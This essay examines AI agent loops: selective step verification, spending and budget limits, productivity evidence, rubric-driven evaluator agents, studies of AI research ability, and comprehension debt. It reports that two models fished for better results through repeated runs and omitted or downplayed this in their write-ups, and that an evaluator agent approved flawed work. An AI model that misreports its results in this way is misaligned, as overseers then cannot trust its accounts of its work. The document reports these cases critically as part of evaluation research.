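A loop can check the finished work, or it can check each step before the agent takes it. Checking each step could prevent an early mistake from wasting the rest of the run, but the cost of the checks adds up. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In an early study, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed several actions at every step and chose among them. Its success rate rose from 75.5% to about 76%, at more than twice the cost.

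Their own system checks only the steps that look doubtful:

1. The coding agent proposes an action, such as a command or an edit.
2. A small model with four billion parameters scores it. The researchers had trained this model on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 had graded after seeing what each one did.
3. If the score is high enough, the harness carries out the action.
4. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the harness carries out the best.

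The table gives averages over three runs with MiniMax-M2.7. Costs are multiples of the cost without any check.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax checks its own actions at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| An untrained small model checks every step | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax picks the best of three finished runs | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| The trained small model checks 3.43% of steps | 77.20% | 1.09 |

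For every 100 tasks, the selective version adds the cost of nine runs and solves 1.73 more tasks, which is about five runs per additional solution. Checking every step with the small model costs the equivalent of about 135 runs per additional solution. If a run costs $1, about $5 for another solution is cheap compared with a person's time, but $135 probably isn't.

Checking every step shortened the runs, by up to 17% for MiniMax, because the agent made fewer detours. But the runs would have had to be 42% shorter to offset the small model's checks, and 66% shorter to offset MiniMax's checks of its own steps.

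The 1.73-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, though a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount (from 72.60% to 74.27%, at 1.13 times the cost). Zou and colleagues also count the small model as free because it runs on local hardware.

In the row with three finished runs, at least one run was right for 82.2% of tasks. A perfect check would have found a correct run for each of those tasks at three times the basic cost, but having MiniMax choose among the runs brought almost no improvement. Paying for more attempts therefore makes most sense where a dependable check already exists.

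### What companies spend

Published spending figures vary widely. The lowest are averages for Claude Code customers, from Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* and the 2026 version of that page. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of a mid-sized software company that set no limit on tokens. The other figures come from the press: Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026), and Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026), which quotes data from the payments company Ramp.

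| Who | Per person per month |
|---|---|
| Average Claude Code customer, mid-2025 | $50–60 |
| Average Claude Code customer, 2026 | $150–250 |
| Company without token limits, April 2026 | $856 |
| Uber's limit | $1,500 for each coding tool |
| Apple's limit for some engineers, October 2026 | About $4,200 ($200 a day for 21 days) |
| Firms that use AI most heavily, according to Ramp | About $7,500 |

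The limits are ceilings, so typical spending at Uber and Apple may be far lower, and the Ramp figure covers all AI use. Apple's limit was previously $300 a day. Uber set its caps after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months, but Willison (2026) notes that the company would have drawn up that budget in 2025, before anyone could foresee how popular coding agents would become. Part of the overrun was therefore due to a bad forecast. But in a survey cited by Fortune (2026), 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year.

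According to Blake, companies' bills have risen even though the price per token has fallen, because they use far more tokens. Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* reports that token use among the teams Plandek tracks has grown 10 to 13 times since January 2025. At ten times the use, prices would have to fall by 90% to keep a bill level. Companies can also save money by sending requests to cheaper models where possible, which cut AT&T's costs for advanced tasks by up to 56%.

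Nobody knows whether prices will keep falling. Landymore argues that AI companies sell tokens below cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding will cost more than developers' salaries by 2028. In April, even the company without limits was at $856 a month, far below a developer's salary.

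### Do teams deliver more?

In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, using other developers in the same months as a baseline. They estimated that a developer's own use of AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

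Spending on Claude Code per pull request grew more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. If AI raised output 1.46-fold, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests are extra, and each extra one cost roughly $61 in tokens, or about $37 if AI caused the whole increase in pull requests. Both figures are small compared with the labour cost of a pull request, which is about $700 for a developer who costs, say, $15,000 a month and opens 21.

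Those figures leave out review. The company's pull requests tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure wouldn't reveal code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

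*The End of Code Review* (2026) defends such cuts. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the paper argues that agents now catch so many defects that this time is no longer well spent. The reviewing models in BOBA-Bench were right 53% of the time, which is a good reason to doubt that claim.

The gain also shrinks between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Adopting all three generations of AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, raised commits (recorded code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the stages that still depend on people, such as review. A release may contain more changes than it used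 to, so the 30% could understate the gain. But in four large marketplaces, the number of new apps rose while their total use did not.

Two companies that sell tools for measuring engineering teams report smaller effects. In data up to February 2026, DX found that the median organisation's pull requests rose by 7.76% while AI use rose by 65%. It estimates that developers spend about 16% of their day writing code. If agents made only that part instantaneous, output could rise by at most 19% (1/0.84). A gain of 46% therefore suggests either that agents do more than write code or that pull requests overstate what a team achieves. Plandek tracked, for six months, teams that work with agents. The time to develop a change fell by 16%, but the time until it delivered value fell by only 4%, and features delivered per reported bug fell by 27%.

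Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up developers have become harder to run. METR (2026) asked developers to do some tasks with AI and others without, but many declined because they didn't want to work without it. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its new data an unreliable measure of how much.

All these studies cover AI coding tools in general, mostly in interactive use. They show that making code easier to produce can raise output, but that reviewing the code offsets some of the gain. None measures whether running a loop unattended saves money.

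### Budgets, attempt limits and stalled loops

An unattended loop can keep spending money. Lulla and colleagues mention a report of a loop for repairing failed builds that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. The report is anecdotal and doesn't say what the loop achieved. The total is less alarming than it sounds, because a harness that resends the whole history can read 1.6 million tokens in a single forty-step run, and five such runs would use eight million. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that would cost $24.

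Amazon lost far more on an automated job that used Claude to match authors with product listings. According to TechSpot, the job failed and cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and the problem went unnoticed for five months. TechSpot doesn't indicate that the job was an agent loop, but a loop without a spending limit could fail in the same way.

A budget should stop the work before the money is gone. Anthropic's business customers can set limits for the whole organisation, a group or a single user, according to Anthropic. For a single loop, the programmer behind the blog kau.sh recommends a gate that compares the day's spending with a ceiling before each run and refuses to start one that would exceed it. The gate has to count the most that the next run could cost, or the loop can overshoot by a whole run. (The programmer admits to not having built this gate yet.)

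Limiting attempts saves money because a failure is a sign that the task may be too hard. Suppose half a loop's tasks pass the check on 75% of attempts and the other half on 1%, at $5 per attempt. Retrying every task until it passes costs about $253 per task on average, nearly all of it for the hard half. With a limit of three attempts, the loop spends about $21 for each task that passes and leaves roughly half the tasks to a person. After three failures, the next attempt has only about a 2% chance of passing. One of Greyling's loop patterns hands the problem to a person after three attempts.

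A no-progress detector, such as Osmani's rule of ending a loop after two runs without improvement, can stop a loop even earlier. Counting failed tests isn't always enough, because an agent may fix test A and break test B, then fix B and break A again. The code changes every time, so the loop looks active. A script can detect this cycle by comparing the failing tests with those from all earlier runs. Any of these limits can also end a loop one attempt before it would have succeeded.

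### Who benefits from all the tokens?

Some developers suspect that AI companies promote loops because loops consume so many tokens. Lulla and colleagues report that Orosz discusses this under the heading "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as possible. A writer at kau.sh was sceptical for a similar reason, saying that people who praise loops usually don't pay the bills. According to the conference site AI Engineer, the developer Kyle Mistele also objects that such systems are expensive to run without the token budget of a leading AI lab.

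Customers have also encouraged waste. TNW's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used, then dropped the ranking after they inflated their token use.

Vendors do have a commercial interest in loops, but their products can still be worth buying. The sceptic at kau.sh came round to loops after working out how to run them more cheaply. A tiny local model runs often to check for new work, a mid-priced model decides what to do about it, and expensive models run only when there is a reason. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* similarly recommends using a smaller model for most of a task and a stronger one at key moments, such as judging work before it ships. This lowers the cost of each task, but customers may then run more tasks.

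Defenders of loops argue that token prices are falling and that loops save labour. The labour argument is stronger. In the invented example, free tokens would cut the cost only from $80 to $60, while a better acceptance rate would cut it to $50 at full token prices. The $37–61 in tokens for each extra pull request looks cheap compared with a developer's time, provided the changes are worth having and someone has time to review them.

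A team can settle the question for its own loop by recording what each run costs and what happens to the result. Few teams seem to do this. Of the 256 repositories that Lulla and colleagues inspected, 101 had a limit on spending or on the number of turns, but only 10 had a record of costs.

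## Work that depends on judgement

A team can calculate the cost of an accepted change only because someone decides which changes to accept. For a login repair, they can base much of that decision on tests. Other jobs have no suitable test, so premise 2, that a check can tell good work from bad, depends on a person's judgement or a model's approximation of it.

Judgement here means choosing what to want, what counts as good, or what to try next when no test settles the choice. Work that can be tested doesn't qualify, even if the test is expensive or too slow to be practical in a loop. A drug trial may take years and cost millions, but the researchers decide beforehand which result would count as success, then check whether the trial produced it. By contrast, a town choosing between a playground and a car park can count how many people would use each one, but those counts can't establish how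 many parking spaces a playground is worth.

At the other extreme, a program can check all of a Lean proof once someone has chosen the statement to prove. Most jobs mix testable parts with parts that need judgement.

### Four cases

Suppose a shop moves ten years of orders from an old database to a new one. Software can count the records on both sides, compare monthly totals and run the two systems in parallel for a week. The parallel run takes a lot of work, but a discrepancy will show up as a number. Before the work starts, the owner has to judge whether the move is worth the trouble and how long the shop may close for it. Once the owner sets a limit, such as five minutes, a script can test it. A migration can therefore suit a loop even though mistakes would be serious, provided the loop runs on a copy first.

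Tests cover less of the design of the shop's web page. A program can check that the links work, that the text has enough contrast and that the page loads within two seconds. The shop can also test two versions by showing them to different visitors and comparing sales, though this is slow. It still has to decide whether sales are its only goal. A page full of countdown timers may sell more this month but make the shop look tacky, and owners will disagree about whether the extra sales are worth that.

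Research requires judgement at every step. A well-specified experiment can settle a narrow question, but someone has to decide whether the question was worth asking, whether a failure calls for a better experiment or a different idea, and when the evidence is strong enough to publish. Other researchers may take years to reach a verdict on the work, and they don't always agree.

A policy memo on whether a town should charge for street parking could get every checkable fact right, such as the parking revenue of similar towns, and still leave out the best option. A year later, the town can compare the revenue forecast with the actual figure, but that won't show how the memo should have weighed shopkeepers' interests against residents', or what would have happened under an option the town rejected.

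### A rubric for web pages

Two designers may disagree about whether a page is beautiful, and the same model may give different answers on different days. A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading work that has no exact test, replaces that question with narrower ones. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a loop built around a rubric. Claude's pages usually worked but looked bland, and agents that graded their own pages praised even obviously mediocre ones.

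The engineer wrote four criteria:

- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a familiar sign of AI-made pages, fail here.
- Craft: the spacing, contrast and text sizes are technically sound.
- Functionality: visitors can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

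Design quality and originality counted for more, because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. The loop ran like this:

1. A generator agent receives the request and the rubric, and builds a page.
2. A separate evaluator agent opens the page in a browser, moves around it and takes screenshots. Its prompt contains the same rubric, plus examples with detailed scores that bring its grades closer to the engineer's own.
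3. The evaluator scores each criterion and writes a critique.
4. The generator reads the critique and either refines the page or starts again in a different style.
5. The cycle repeats 5 to 15 times, which can take up to four hours.

The scores generally rose and then levelled off. In the most striking run, the generator was asked to build a website for a Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it had a polished dark page, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

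More rounds didn't always help. The engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so a loop of this kind should keep every version for a person to compare.

Even the first page, made before any critique, looked better than one made without the rubric. Part of the gain therefore came from using the criteria as a prompt, which takes far less time than a four-hour loop. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the rubric also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike. This is a mild version of the problem with premise 4, in which work drifts towards whatever the check rewards.

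### From a page to a whole application

The engineer then extended the method to whole applications by adding a planner, an agent that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. The evaluator then uses the running program as a customer would and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives the reasons.

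One test request was for a program for making simple video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features in ten stages, and one stage had 27 criteria. For comparison, the engineer gave the same sentence to a single agent. Its program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's and produced a game that the engineer could play, though a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

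The evaluator needed a lot of work before it was useful. At first it would find a real problem, conclude that it was minor, and approve the work. Several times, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its instructions. Even then it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the work only at the end of a build. Building a music production program took about four hours and $124 in tokens. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button didn't record. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music was limited. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone.

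### Why one report can't settle it

The same person wrote the criteria, adjusted the evaluator to match personal preferences and judged the results, knowing which system had produced them, so the pages probably came closer to that person's taste. The video game comparison ran each system only once, and the budgets were so unequal that choosing the best of twenty attempts by the single agent might have worked as well. The engineer's employer also sells the model.

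Many of the faults the evaluator found didn't involve taste. For example, an ordinary test would catch a recording button that doesn't record. The report is therefore better evidence that a separate agent can find missing functions than that it can recognise good design.

A fairer test would give several briefs to the loop and to a single agent with the same budget, then have designers rank the pages without knowing which system made them. Such comparisons can still be flawed. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined a pilot benchmark of 250 pairs of designs. The experts' preferred design came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first design would have scored the same. A program using only a clue in the file names could have scored 91.2%. Shuffling the order within each pair and renaming the files removes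 both shortcuts.

A good score would still leave open whose taste it measures. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "more tasteful", and according to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), a spokesperson explained that its work is closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. By that definition, taste is agreement with experts, which researchers can measure. *DesignTaste* (2026) treats its scores only as measures of the five qualities its judge was instructed to assess. A rubric can help a judge apply a standard consistently, but a person first has to decide what they want and choose the standard.

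### Three tests of AI research

Evaluators have studied research more closely than other work that depends on judgement, and their results seem to conflict. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

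By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left its reruns out. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which took up some of the time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

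Newer models also failed to match the human method fully, even though their training data probably included it. So carrying out the idea was part of the difficulty, along with coming up with it. However, the test covers only one method, which people published because it worked.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the character of a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more for GPUs to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6.

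They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. The authors also found some of the initial ideas similar to their own first approaches. The agents went wrong after that. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and left more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

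Feedback from other models didn't fix the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted one in about fifteen rounds. Its objections often matched the human experts', but it listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Premise 3 failed here because the agents couldn't use a largely correct rejection to improve their work.

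Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves in a different way. A rerun of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex reproduced nearly all of the failures, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain them. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting. If anything, the agents dropped attractive claims too readily.

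### Where a model beat the experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable result by testing a narrower skill. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their eight tasks don't test picking problems. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on one GPU or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt at each task became the standard.

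The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches after 20, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't mean that its final results were 2.3 times as good. It cost an average of $282 per run, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks.

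The tasks explain much of the apparent conflict.

| | Epoch AI | Kirgis and colleagues | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model received | A method to beat and a way to measure progress | A research question | A fixed problem and a quick score for each submission |
| What it had to supply | A new method | The method, the evidence and a decision on when it was enough | The next experiment and a reading of the last one |
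| Standard | A successful human method | A leading conference | The best of at least two experts |
| Result | 15% of the human gain for one model, none for the other | Both papers rejected | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, statistically level with the best experts, but the authors rejected both of its papers. It could choose a sensible next experiment when it had a score for the last one, but it could not decide whether a line of research was worth continuing.

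Having a score isn't the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had one too, but that task also required something new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how much they departed from published methods, and it found none with a truly invented component. The human experts produced none either, so skillfully tuning and combining known methods was enough to win on these tasks.

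TasteVal also tested models on four tasks without showing them the score. The models were told only that a hidden score existed, not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, it is plausible that removing clear feedback roughly halves a model's efficiency.

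### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, loops will keep improving at repairs and proofs while people continue to handle memos and research programmes. Another result from Epoch AI fits this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met its standard for employees, although two of them lead its general index of AI capability.

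There is good evidence of a gap but little evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements of open-ended work over time. All three writers are also co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so its two rejections don't count as separate support. TasteVal's experiment with the hidden score is mild evidence against a growing gap. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and more than nine times as efficient with it hidden, so the newer model's lead didn't shrink when the feedback became vague.

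The opposing view is that better judges and rubrics will close the gap by making open-ended work checkable. Kirgis and colleagues make part of this case, arguing that a model that could reliably judge research could also provide the signal needed to train better researchers. The AI reviewers in their study rejected both papers, but both were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have accepted good work.

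Other tests have included both better and worse work. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree in an estimated 77% of cases. More reasoning effort raised the model's score from 48% to 60%. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, cites other Anthropic figures from real research sessions. Judges preferred Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and a Mythos model's in 60%.

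Based on these numbers, models seem to be getting better at judging research, though they remain weak at producing concrete ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but were much worse at matching its specific approaches. This measure is imperfect because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

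Better judges also need a standard that experts agree on. TASTE reports that its researchers agreed with outside colleagues only 53% of the time before discussing their scores, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and after leaving out choices that people weren't sure about. Better judges will probably close much of the gap where experts agree on what is good but find it tedious to check, as in spotting an experiment that is too small. Where the experts themselves disagree, as they would over the parking memo, there is no consensus for a rubric to reproduce, and a more capable judge only applies one side's preferences more consistently.

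### What people lose by not looking

A person acting as the verifier can check work only as well as they understand it. Leaving a loop unattended can reduce that understanding. Software researchers call the result comprehension debt, the growing gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. The gap causes problems later, when something breaks or the customer wants a change.

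*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) draws on 621 diaries by 207 students. Some added AI-written code to their projects without knowing why it worked, then got stuck when they needed to modify it. Others skipped verification or lost the habit of solving problems themselves. But some used the AI to explain the code, which helped them understand it better.

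Professionals do this too, sometimes on purpose. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software agents, described the routine as "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." When a bug appears later, some teams hand the code back to an AI and rerun the tests. This can work as long as the AI can fix the code, but it doesn't make the team any better able to judge the fix.

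*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to the debt. A developer who delegates a lot can still understand the result by testing and explaining it, while a single obscure component can cause serious trouble if everything depends on it. Diaries and interviews can't show how common the problem is, because people may not notice what they have failed to understand.

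*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) directly measures how well people understand code they have just produced. Its 35 participants write some code themselves and generate some with a model, then search for small deliberate errors in their own code and in code they have never seen. Most earlier experiments instead tested how well people understood a library or an existing project after using an AI assistant. A team can use the same method by altering a few lines of a loop's output and checking whether the person responsible can find the change.

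Cognitive surrender goes further than comprehension debt, in which a person doesn't understand the work. Someone who has surrendered may understand it well but has stopped asking whether it is right. Macedo lists both as risks of loops but measures neither. The council officer who reads a model's parking memo, finds it clear and adopts its recommendation may never consider the option it left out. Epoch AI's models produced detailed write-ups of methods that did very little, and someone who read only the write-ups could easily have been persuaded.

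Tired reviewers may also approve changes unread, but rest or a shorter queue could help them. Surrender might persist even when reviewers have plenty of time, because a fluent answer removes the reason to think. Writing down the options and criteria before opening the model's draft is an easy and sensible precaution, though its effect on agent loops is untested.

### How far to let a loop run

Macedo's rule is that a loop is only as autonomous as the level at which its verifier actually operates. More generally, an agent should act without a person only as far as something dependable can check the results. A loop can rehearse the database migration all night, because the comparisons will expose a mistake before the shop switches over. It can remove broken links from the web page and produce six designs, but the owner chooses between them. A research agent can run a planned series of experiments,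 but it should check with a person before it abandons the hypothesis. An agent can collect figures and set out the options for the memo, but people who answer to the town still weigh them.

One objection is that people often hand over decisions they can't check. Patients can't grade a surgeon's choices during an operation, so they rely on the surgeon's record. Opus 5.5 has a better record than the experts on TasteVal's tasks, and a laboratory that made a person approve each experiment would probably pay more for worse results.

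The objection is correct that nobody needs to check every decision. But a record consists of results that someone checked, so it justifies autonomy only for similar work. Opus 4.8 is an example of how little a good record at choosing experiments can reveal about a model's ability to write a paper. The rule still has a drawback where no such record can exist. If a model were already better than the council at weighing the interests of shopkeepers against those of residents, the town would have no way to find out, and the rule would keep the council in charge.
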